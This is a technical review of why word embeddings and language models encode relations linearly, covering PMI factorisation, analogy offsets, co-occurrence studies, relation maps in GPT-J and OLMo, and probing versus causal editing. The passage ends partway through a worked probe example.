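Let P(i) be the probability of word i in a text, and P(i, j) the probability that i and j occur within a few words of each other. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. If "crown" occurs near "queen" eight times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 8, or 2.08.

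Word2vec never computes this table, but its training approximately factorises it, which means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with no limit on the number of dimensions, the best skip-gram vectors satisfy

v_i · v_j = PMI(i, j) − β

where β is a constant that depends on a training setting. (Strictly, v_j comes from a second set of vectors that word2vec keeps for context words.) Real word vectors have only a few hundred entries, so they can't reproduce the whole table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain that models like word2vec learn the top eigenvectors of a matrix close to the PMI table. Each eigenvector is a pattern that gives every word a number, perhaps high for feminine words and low for masculine ones, and the top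 ones account for most of the table.

The developers of GloVe proposed a condition under which offsets should match. "Food" is about as common near "king" as near "queen", while "dress" is more common near "queen" than near "king", and also more common near "woman" than near "man". Suppose the ratios agree for every context word χ:

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

Here p(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near "king". Since PMI(χ, king) = log p(χ | king) − log p(χ), taking logarithms gives

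PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen) = PMI(χ, man) − PMI(χ, woman)

Replacing each PMI with a dot product makes β cancel, which leaves

v_χ · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0

This holds for every word χ. If the vectors v_χ span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so king − queen = man − woman.

A relation therefore has a constant offset if, for each surrounding word, replacing the subject with the object changes that word's frequency by the same factor in every pair. Regular plurals should come close, because words such as "these" and "are" become more common around any plural. Synonyms should not, because the small difference in use between "sofa" and "couch" is unrelated to the one between "help" and "aid".

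### Arora's random walk

Neither equality in this derivation is exact. Arora, Li and colleagues report an average error of 17 per cent when they fit dot products to PMI in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*. Solving an analogy combines six dot products, and the best answer often scores only slightly higher than the next, so errors of this size could easily lead to the wrong answer.

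To explain why they don't, Arora and colleagues model how text arises. A vector c represents the current topic and drifts slowly at random. At each step, the probability of producing word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so the likely words are those whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as c. Words with similar vectors then tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the model implies approximately that

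log P(w) = |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log P(w, w′) = |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting log P(w) and log P(w′) from the second line leaves PMI(w, w′) = v_w · v_w′ / d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's argument, this one applies to vectors with few dimensions.

The even spread also reduces the errors. Every word in the vocabulary gives one equation for the offset between "king" and "queen". Arora and colleagues had a vocabulary of 68,430 words, so finding an offset with 300 entries would be a regression with far more equations than unknowns, and most of the error averages out. Under their assumptions, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n) for d entries and n words, which is 0.07 for these numbers. In their own vectors, the offsets of a relation had an average cosine of 0.51 with the relation's main direction and only 0.035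 with the second most important direction.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to this model in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. If word vectors had no preferred direction, as the model assumes, the d largest eigenvalues of the PMI table would all be equal, but in Wikipedia text they vary widely. The model also places no constraint on where words lie, so nothing in it makes king and queen differ in the same way as man and woman, and the equal ratios must be assumed separately. Korchinski and colleagues find this implausible because the top eigenvectors of real tables already correspond to the kinds of meaning that analogies test.

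The first objection weakens the derivation of PMI more than it weakens the error-averaging argument. That argument only requires that no direction be much weaker than the rest, and the weakest direction in Arora and colleagues' vectors was about a third as strong as a typical one.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) gives another explanation, which makes no assumptions about how vectors are spread. The PMI between a pair of words {a, b} and a third word c equals PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) plus an error term, which is zero if a and b occur independently of each other both in general and near c. Adding the vectors for a and b therefore approximates combining the two words, and the approximation fails when the error terms are large.

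### Two attributes and four words

Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or male and royal or not. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together, by one factor if the words share its value and by another if they don't.

In a small example, the four words king, queen, man and woman are equally common. The factor for gender is 1.5 if two words agree and 0.5 if they differ, and the factor for royalty is 1.8 if they agree and 0.2 if they differ. King and queen differ in gender and agree in royalty, so they occur together 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 0.9 = −0.11.

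| PMI | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.99 | −0.11 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| queen | −0.11 | 0.99 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| man | −1.20 | −2.30 | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| woman | −2.30 | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

Write g = 1 for female and −1 for male, and r = 1 for royal and −1 for not royal. Every entry in the table then equals

−0.65 + 0.55 g g′ + 1.10 r r′

These are the dot products of the vectors (0.74g, 1.05r), apart from the constant −0.65, which acts as the shift β. King is at (−0.74, 1.05), queen at (0.74, 1.05), man at (−0.74, −1.05) and woman at (0.74, −1.05). The offsets from king to queen and from man to woman are both (1.48, 0).

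The logarithm is essential because it turns the product of the two factors into a sum with a separate term for each attribute. Without it, the table would contain 0.9 for king and queen instead of −0.11, and vectors that reproduced the table exactly would need extra coordinates. One of these would depend on the product of gender and royalty, which rises from king to queen and falls from man to woman. The cosine between the two offsets would drop from 1 to 0.11. Korchinski and colleagues found the same tendency in Wikipedia, where vectors built from the logarithm solved more of the Google questions than those built from the raw ratios.

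In the model, every combination of attributes is a word, which is not true of English. But in a simulation with 12 attributes, the analogies still worked after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 per cent of the words, which removed about 98 per cent of the table, and added noise to the rest. They acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving words like "bank" a single meaning and ignoring attributes that form hierarchies.

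If the model is roughly right, a relation has a constant offset when the two words in each pair differ in one attribute, and the effect of that attribute on the context doesn't depend on the words' other attributes. This would explain why a constant offset works so badly for animals and their shelters. The change in context from "fox" to "den" has little in common with the change from "bee" to "hive".

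### Months and the rotation between them

Relations based on continuous attributes can take another linear form. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April are related much as April and May are.

If the PMI between two months depends only on the distance between them, moving every month forward by one leaves all the dot products between their vectors unchanged. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so one orthogonal matrix takes every month to the month after. Karkada and colleagues show that the strongest patterns in such a PMI table are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, which place the months on a circle. The same text statistics can therefore produce a constant offset for gender and a rotation for months.

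When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The twelve months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and many other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

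### Deleting every sentence that contains a pair

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested the same idea by retraining word2vec on edited versions of a three-billion-word web corpus. For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal". A stricter version removed every sentence with any two words from the relation's list, including "Lisbon" and "Spain". They then added new sentences that each contained only one of the words, to keep each word about as frequent as before. The table gives the percentage of analogy questions solved, with the input words excluded as answers.

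| Relation | Original text | Pairs removed | Strict version with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 61.7 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| All capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 33.6 |
| Currencies | 8.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| US cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Family and gender | 91.1 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| Nationalities | 86.4 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| **Average of these six** | 51.9 | 43.7 | 42.7 |
| **Average of 20 BATS relations** | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.0 |

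Replacing the sentences matters because removing them also removes information about the individual words. For people and their occupations, accuracy fell from 45.1 to 12.0 per cent with strict removal, but only to 34.9 per cent with replacement.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that examples of a relation are not the main source of its regularity. The averages support this, but accuracy on capitals fell by over a third for vectors trained without the pairs. Given Australia and Canberra as the example, these vectors ranked Barcelona first as the capital of Spain, Valencia second and Madrid fifth. The offset still led from a country to its large cities but no longer reliably picked out the capital.

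The model of Korchinski and colleagues explains why analogies largely survive the removal of these word pairs. In the four-word example, the entries that pair "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman" make up a quarter of the table. With d attributes, the pairs that differ only in gender make up 1/2^d of the table, or one entry in 256 when d is 8. The vectors depend on patterns across the whole table, so these entries hardly affect them. Almost all the evidence about "queen" comes from words other than "king", such as "she" and "dress".

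### The same argument inside a language model

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, extend the argument about ratios to the unembedding. A language model computes the probability of a next token from the dot product between the final hidden state f(x) for the context x and the token's output vector. The ratio of two probabilities therefore satisfies

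log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (king − queen)

If this ratio equals the ratio for man and woman in every context that leaves gender open, the two differences must have the same component along each of those contexts' hidden states.

That condition is strict, and Jiang and colleagues found parallel differences in simulations even where it failed. They trace this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step. In contexts that settle the gender completely, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero. For each pair of words, this amounts to separating the same two groups of contexts. If the hidden states stay fixed, gradient descent on a simplified version of the problem makes the differences for all pairs point in the same direction.

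This result concerns concepts with two values and the offsets between output vectors. It doesn't explain why an affine map takes a country's hidden state to its capital, or why such maps work for only some facts.

### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training text. They estimated Jacobian maps for 24 of the factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues had compiled, using GPT-J and two OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. The OLMo models have public training data and saved copies from different stages of training.

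Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of text for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence (the text a model processes at one time) or, for GPT-J, in the same document. The text didn't have to state the relation, so mentions of France and Paris in unrelated sentences also counted. They compared each relation's average count with its causality score, the success rate of edits based on the inverse of the map. They preferred this score to faithfulness because a model early in training may give nearly every subject the same answer, which a map can easily match.

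The correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.82. It was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations reached an average causality score above 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred a certain number of times on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (six billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
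| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one, though three models are too few to establish an effect of model size. Some relations below the thresholds also had high scores, so the thresholds are not strict requirements.

Relations that were already common enough early in training usually scored high at that stage. Some did well in OLMo-7B after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the total, so the length of training alone can't explain the pattern.

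Linear relations mostly developed alongside the model's knowledge of the facts. In the final OLMo-7B, the causality score and the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt differed by 11 percentage points on average. The clearest exception was the relation between stars and their constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

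This exception looks like a fact that the model recalls without a linear map, but the names of the stars may partly explain the result. Rohweder and colleagues mention that the data include names such as "rho01 Cnc", and "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model can name the constellation by expanding the abbreviation, even if no text in its training data places the star in Cancer. High accuracy on rare stars is then less surprising, and it is only weak evidence of how the model stores facts that can't be inferred from a name.

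Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict frequencies from the quality of the linear maps. On relations left out of the training, their predictions of how often an individual fact's object occurs were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time, some 30 points better than predictions from the model's own probabilities and accuracy. But their predictions of how often the subject and object occur together were only slightly better than always guessing the average.

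### Random facts that become linear

The training text contains regularities that might make relations linear, such as capital cities appearing in similar contexts. Ravfogel and colleagues removed these regularities by training small transformers on random facts. Their data has N subjects and R relations, and each relation randomly pairs the subjects one-to-one with N attributes. Knowing one subject's attribute then gives no useful clue to another's.

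They first prove that a transformer with a single layer can store all N × R facts with embeddings of only

d = 6R log N + 1

dimensions. In the construction, each subject's vector consists of R blocks, and each block holds a code for the subject's attribute under one relation. The codes can be short because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length. For example, twelve binary digits are enough to distinguish 4,096 attributes. Squaring the number of subjects only about doubles the dimension, whereas doubling the number of relations also doubles it.

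The subject's vector is then a sum of attribute vectors, one for each relation:

s = A₁c₁ + A₂c₂ + … + A_R c_R

Here c_r is the code of the subject's attribute under relation r, and the matrix A_r puts it in block r. Another matrix can extract c_r from that block, so every relation is linear. The only remaining task is to select the block for the relation in the question, which a small neural network can do.

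Training produced similar solutions. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, the models learned every fact when the embeddings had at least 128 dimensions. In separate experiments with 8 relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects, the smallest embedding dimension that sufficed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression for each relation from subject vectors to attribute vectors. In models with enough dimensions, these regressions predicted the right attribute for nearly all held-out subjects.

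A control experiment froze the subject and attribute embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. These models could also learn every fact, but they needed 512 dimensions instead of 128 for 16 relations. The linear readout from the subject embeddings fell to chance, because random vectors contain no information about random facts. The same kind of readout was moderately successful on the hidden states after the layer. A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly even when its subject embedding has no linear relation to the answer, because the other weights store the fact.

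Another test suggests that the rest of the network had learned to select attributes rather than memorise them. Ravfogel and colleagues drew a new set of random facts, wrote them into the subject embeddings using the fitted linear maps, and left the other weights unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. Models with too few dimensions also made the kind of errors the construction predicts. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78 to 84 per cent of errors were attributes of the right subject under a different relation, compared with 0.37 per cent by chance.

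These experiments show that linear relations can form because they are a compact way to store several facts about one subject. The experiments don't explain why only some relations are linear, because all the relations they use have the same form and all the facts are equally common. Ravfogel and colleagues list frequency among the factors they left out.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Analogies in word vectors still largely work when co-occurrences of their word pairs are removed from the training text, yet in language models the number of co-occurrences predicts how linear a relation is. This is partly because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. A gender analogy needs only a shared offset, which word2vec can learn from the separate contexts of "king" and "queen". Which constellation a star belongs to is an individual fact, and a model can hardly learn it from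 texts that never mention both, unless the star's name gives it away. Capitals are an intermediate case. The context of "Madrid" shows that it is a large Spanish city, but sentences that mention it together with Spain help to distinguish it from Barcelona, which is consistent with the large drop in accuracy on capitals when their pairs are removed.

Co-occurrence could predict linearity simply because a model can't represent a fact it hasn't learned, and it may need to see a pair together to learn the fact. The close agreement between causality and accuracy in Merullo and colleagues' results makes this plausible.

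The measures also differ. The analogy test checks for a constant offset, and its score depends partly on how near the answer is to the query. Merullo and colleagues test an affine map by editing hidden states, and their main score doesn't require the new object to become the model's top answer. Removing the pairs might lower one score and not the other, but none of these studies applied both measures to the same model.

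Chiang and colleagues also changed the text while keeping the relation the same, whereas Merullo and colleagues compared different relations in unaltered text. Countries and their largest cities differ from companies and their CEOs in many ways besides frequency. For instance, the cities have shorter and more familiar names than the CEOs, and there are far fewer cities. Any of these differences could contribute to the correlation of 0.82.

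The result depends heavily on method. In a newer comparison, Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in the training data of OLMo-3-7B for 28 relations and measured faithfulness instead of causality. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with subject-object co-occurrence, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone and 0.14 for the frequency of the subject. They favour an explanation based on how readily a subject evokes its object.

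Following one relation through a single model's training removes some of the differences between countries and companies, because the relation stays the same. But the counts for the subject, the object and the pair all rise together as the model trains on more text, so we can't tell from OLMo's checkpoints which of these counts makes a relation linear.

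## Does the linear map capture the relation or a property of the subject?

A linear map fitted to cities and their countries takes the vector for Naples to the vector for Italy. It may have learned which country a city is in, or only which country a thing is most associated with, in which case it would also take pizza to Italy. Cities can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because a city is nearly always most associated with the country it is in. Some people are better test cases. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States, but a map that had learned only the association would give the same answer for his country of birth and his country of death.

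A shuffled-pair baseline can't distinguish a map that captures the relation from one that finds the country associated with each city, since both would beat every shuffle. The subject's hidden state doesn't specify the relation. In "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J computes the hidden state at "Davis" before it processes "plays the". The completed examples at the start of the prompt could still reveal the relation, so Hernandez and colleagues also took hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. Their maps worked about as well on these. The hidden state must therefore contain information relevant to many relations, and anything specific to one relation must come from the map's matrix W or its constant b.

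### Classifiers that ignored the pairing

Research on word vectors ran into a related problem a decade earlier. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, discuss a result that Omer Levy and colleagues published in 2015. It concerned classifiers that decide whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". A linear classifier that receives both vectors computes

score(s, o) = p·s + q·o + c

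where p, q and c come from training. No term contains both s and o. If "animal" is a typical broader term, q·o is large for every subject, and the classifier is likely to accept "animal" as a broader term for "sofa" too. A linear classifier that receives the offset o − s has the same flaw, because p·(o − s) also splits into one part for each word.

More training can't remove the flaw, since for any p, q and c

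score(cat, animal) + score(sofa, furniture) = score(cat, furniture) + score(sofa, animal)

If the classifier accepts both correct pairs by giving them positive scores, it must also accept at least one of the wrong pairs.

Roller and Erk agreed with Levy and colleagues but examined why such classifiers often do well. They compared q with the vectors of the contexts in which words occur, and found that many of the closest were "such as" phrases, like "animals such as cats". The classifier had learned a general sign that a word is a broader term, not just a list of such words, but it still ignored which subject the term belonged to. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, classified offsets from 15 relations. Accuracy was high when every test pair belonged to one of the relations, but poor when they added random pairs. Training on automatically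 generated wrong pairs improved accuracy substantially.

An affine map doesn't have this flaw. Its score for an object with output vector u is u·Ws + u·b, and the first term depends on both the subject and the object. Only the second term favours the same objects for every subject. With language models, the map does connect each subject to its own object, but it may do so in the same way for several relations.

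### Using one relation's map on another

In October 2025 Christ and colleagues tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every relation, including its own. For the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues compiled, this gives 47 × 47 = 2,209 scores. They call the score faithfulness, but they compare the map's answer with the true object instead of the model's own answer, so a map that reproduces one of GPT-J's mistakes is counted as wrong.

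Most maps did best on their own relation, but many also had some success on other relations, where several scored above 0.7. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, many chosen to overlap, and found blocks of relations whose maps were partly interchangeable.

| Block | Some of its relations |
|---|---|
| Country | landmark and country; language and the country where people mainly speak it |
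| Gender | occupation, university degree or character trait and stereotypical gender |
| Antonym | adjective and antonym; noun and antonym |
| Copying | computer chip and manufacturer; theorem and the mathematician it is named after |

Maps for relations with no property in common scored zero on each other's subjects. The same kind of blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country or gender associated with a subject, and don't encode particular relations.

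Some blocks are better evidence for this than others. The three maps for stereotypical gender scored about 0.65 on each other's subjects, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the traits' own map. But with only two possible answers, always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time. The copying block reflects the wording of names, since "Noether's theorem" already contains the answer. Similarly, the first-letter map worked well for superlatives, probably because "strongest" and "strong" begin with the same token. The country block is more convincing because it has many possible answers and very different kinds of subject.

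The blocks also don't follow the properties exactly, so sharing a property was not enough to make two maps interchangeable. Christ and colleagues expected all the gender relations to form one block but found two, one for roles such as occupations and another for named people such as actors and athletes. They also expected the age relations to overlap, but these did not overlap at all.

The scores can also be higher because two relations share answers. The original data include both the capital and the largest city for 18 countries, and Rohweder and colleagues count only nine where the two differ. A map that gave every largest city correctly would therefore also give half of these capitals correctly.

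### Forty-seven maps in under a million numbers

For GPT-J, 47 full matrices have about 788 million entries. Christ and colleagues trained much smaller networks to produce all 47 maps. The simpler of their two designs works in four steps, shown here with one of the size combinations they tried.

1. A matrix shared by all relations reduces the subject's 4,096 numbers to 50.
2. Another matrix reduces a vector that represents the relation to 30 numbers.
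3. A shared table of 50 × 30 × 50 numbers combines the two results into 50 new numbers.
4. A third matrix expands these to 4,096 numbers, from which the model's output layer predicts the object.

This takes 4,096 × (50 + 30 + 50) + 50 × 30 × 50 = 607,480 parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than both the 47 separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41, and separately trained low-rank maps. With a million parameters in total, 47 separate maps could each have a rank of at most 2, because raising the rank of every map by one adds 2 × 4,096 × 47 = 385,024 parameters.

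Christ and colleagues point out that the compression also works on the original 47 relations, which overlap very little. So although the compression seems to suggest that the maps do much the same thing, they may share only their input and output directions and combine them in different ways.

They also tested the networks on a held-out quarter of the pairs. Average accuracy across the 79 relations was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the majority baseline. The networks beat the baseline on 49 relations, matched it on 8 and fell short on 22. The scores on those 22 are not evidence of either a relation or a property.

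The network computes each map from the relation's vector, so it can also produce maps for relations it was not trained on. It beat the majority baseline on 15 of 20 such relations, but it succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. One would expect this if the network had learned a small set of properties.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues trained the network on three quarters of 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and its average accuracy on the rest was 0.96. Here the map has to depend on the relation, because no single property of the number 13 could give both 19 for "plus 6" and 10 for "minus 3".

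### Adding up subject and relation

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe how coarse properties could be enough to answer specific questions. A model's final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of its parts, so one can estimate how much each attention head adds to each token's score. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads use almost only information about the subject. They raise the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads use almost only the words of the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. The right answer gets the highest score because both kinds of head add to it.

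The following scores are invented. They show how this could work for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Token | Added by the subject | Added by the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An affine map has the same form, where Ws corresponds to the subject's contribution and b to the relation's. On this view, the relation determines only what kind of answer is wanted. However, the separation is incomplete in Pythia, where some heads combine both sources. Preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

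### Predicting linearity without the relation

If a map mainly picks out what a subject evokes, researchers should be able to predict which relations are linear without using the relations. Rohweder and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with a method they call the entity lens.

1. They put entities of one type, such as countries, into the prompt "{} is known for" and calculated the model's derivatives at each, as for a Jacobian map.
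2. They multiplied the average of these derivatives by the hidden state of the subject they wanted to test. (One version first subtracts the hidden states of the other entities.)
3. They used the unembedding to rank every token by the result, and looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation.

The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B. The rank is the median over a relation's subjects, calculated here from the logarithms that Rohweder and colleagues report.

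| Relation | Subjects per object | Median rank of the answer | Faithfulness of the relation's own map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 1.3 | 3 | 89 |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 7 | 87.5 |
| Athlete and sport | 63.6 | 17 | 95 |
| Landmark and continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92 |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7.5 |
| Company and headquarters | 4.1 | 17,000 | 54 |
| Person and university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59 |
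| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5 |

The lens score and faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that how linear a relation looks depends largely on how readily its subjects evoke their objects.

They checked whether the number of possible answers could explain the correlation. Relations with more subjects per object tended to have more faithful maps (0.355), but this number had almost no correlation with the lens score (0.086). Removing its influence from both gives

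(0.736 − 0.355 × 0.086) / √((1 − 0.355²)(1 − 0.086²)) = 0.757

so the correlation becomes slightly stronger. Removing the influence of how common the answer tokens are as well raises it to 0.784. Leaving out all relations with one type of subject, such as people, kept it between 0.70 and 0.80.

The method is less reliable than these checks suggest. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it was only 0.34 with the original prompt. Rohweder and colleagues report results for eight prompts in that model, and the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across them. Applying the unembedding to the subject's hidden state, with no derivatives, gave a correlation of 0.79 in the same model. This simpler method also ignores the relation, so its result supports the general idea but casts doubt on the particular lens.

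The lens is also a poor predictor of how well a map does on individual facts. If a map works for subjects that readily evoke their objects, it should do better within a relation on the facts that the lens ranks highly, but the median correlation was only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the associations included "machining", since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools.

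### Answers cut to their first token

Scoring only the first token of an answer affects the results for both the maps and the lens. In the relations that Hernandez and colleagues compiled, 61 per cent of the distinct mothers share a first token with another mother. The figure is 58 per cent for fathers and 45 per cent for universities. In effect, a correct answer about a father requires little more than his first name.

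For the relation between people and the universities they attended, the linear map's faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B is 59 per cent, but always answering "University" would match the model just as often. The score is therefore no evidence that the map captures where anyone studied. The lens ranks the model's answer so low because "University" is not associated with any particular person.

Such artefacts can change a study's conclusion. If Rohweder and colleagues had kept the spurious perfect scores for presidents' years of birth and election, the correlation over 28 relations would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. Smaller errors remain in their comparison of capitals and largest cities. The model spells São Paulo "Sao", which counts as wrong. The letter "N" would count as a correct answer for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. Comparing complete answers would remove these errors.

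### Swapping the matrix and keeping the constant

Rohweder and colleagues also tested directly which part of a map contains the relation. They used the 22 countries from their test of capitals, where the capital is not the largest city and OLMo-3-7B knows both cities. They combined the constant b from the map for capitals with the matrix W from the map for largest cities, and vice versa. They did the same with 24 athletes, using the sport each one plays and their position. The table gives the number of correct answers.

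| Answer wanted | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix of the other relation | Entity lens in place of the matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The matrix for largest cities produces as many capitals as the matrix for capitals when the constant comes from the map for capitals. For Turkey, for example, either matrix might raise the scores of both Ankara and Istanbul, and the constant might then put Ankara ahead because it raises the scores of capitals in general. If so, the matrix would mainly extract information about the subject, and the relation would be mainly in the constant.

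The matrices are not fully interchangeable, however. A matrix from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, so it matters that the matrix comes from a relation whose objects are cities. The entity lens worked well for athletes but poorly for countries. The samples are also small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the scaling factor β partly using the same athletes and seven of the same countries. But when they estimated the constants from 500 random sets of other subjects, swapping the matrices still reduced the number of correct answers by only one or two on average.

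### How much is specific to the relation?

Most maps still work best on their own relation, but this is only weak evidence against Christ and colleagues, because most of the original 47 relations have different kinds of answer. A map that extracts whatever colour a fruit suggests would also do best on fruit colours and fail on capitals.

Another reply is that the entity lens makes its largest errors for relations with very few or very many possible answers. The lens score predicts a faithfulness of about 45 per cent for fathers, but the map reaches only 7.5 per cent. Faithfulness is also far below the prediction for mothers and CEOs. These errors limit what the lens can predict, but they don't reveal relation-specific linear structure, because no map in the study works for these relations. At the other extreme, maps do better than predicted for the gender of first names, for universities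 and for the continents of landmarks. The gender map is right 53 per cent of the time with only two possible answers, and the university map does no better than always giving the same answer. Only the continent map, at 92 per cent, could be a real success that the lens fails to predict, and confirming this would require the majority baseline.

Better evidence would come from two relations that have the same possible answers but pair them differently with the same subjects. Suppose that Einstein's vector and the vector of someone who moved from the United States to Germany go through maps with the same matrix, one for country of birth and one for country of death. Let M(s, o) be the part of an object's score that comes from the matrix. The part from the constant depends only on the object and the relation. For both countries of birth to come first, it must be true that

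M(Einstein, Germany) + M(emigrant, US) > M(Einstein, US) + M(emigrant, Germany)

because each side also receives the constant's contribution for Germany and for the US once, and these cancel. For both countries of death to come first, the inequality must point the other way. One shared matrix therefore can't answer all four questions, whatever the two constants are.

Capitals and largest cities don't meet this condition, since a constant can favour capitals as a class. The arithmetic relations may not meet it either. If numbers lie along a line, "plus 6" and "minus 3" can use the same matrix and differ only in the constant. Random facts do meet it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on relations that each paired the same subjects with the same pool of attributes in a different random order. The linear readouts worked on held-out subjects, so their matrices must have differed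 between relations.

A transformer can therefore learn linear maps that are specific to a relation, at least when training requires it. For natural facts in large models, the evidence so far favours a coarser structure in which related questions share much of a matrix. Rohweder and colleagues consider fathers and mothers the strongest available test because the two relations share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, but neither map is accurate enough for swapping them to be informative. Country of birth and country of death would be a more practical pair, tested on people for whom the two differ, because models name countries much more reliably than parents.

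## Does linear predictability show that the model uses linear relations?

An affine map can predict a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. The hidden state for France may contain information about Paris that no later layer uses, and a map fitted to such states would still predict the capitals. To test whether the model relies on that information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answers change.

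### Four claims behind a good fit

A good linear fit can seem to support several claims, but each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| One can recover the object from the subject's vector | A probe of any kind finds the objects of held-out subjects and beats the baselines |
| One can recover it linearly | A linear or affine map does the same |
| The model's own computation uses the linear relation | Edits along the map's directions change the answers as the map predicts, and other edits of the same size do not |
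| The model stores relations in general this way | The edits work for a broad range of relations, and the weights that produce the subject's vector have a matching structure |

Most experiments on relations test whether the relations can be recovered linearly. Hernandez and colleagues also edited hidden states, which worked much better for capitals than for CEOs.

### A probe that uses what the model ignores

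Suppose each musician's hidden state has two coordinates. The model's score for "trumpet" minus its score for "guitar" is twice the first coordinate, and the second coordinate has no effect on the output. We fit a least-squares probe on musicians A to D to predict 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists.

| Musician | Hidden state | Trumpet score minus guitar score | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
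|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 1) | 1.2 | trumpet | trumpet |
| B | (1.4, 1) | 2.8 | trumpet | trumpet |
| C | (−0.6, −1) | −1.2 | guitar | guitar |
| D | (−1.4, −1) | −2.8 | guitar | guitar |
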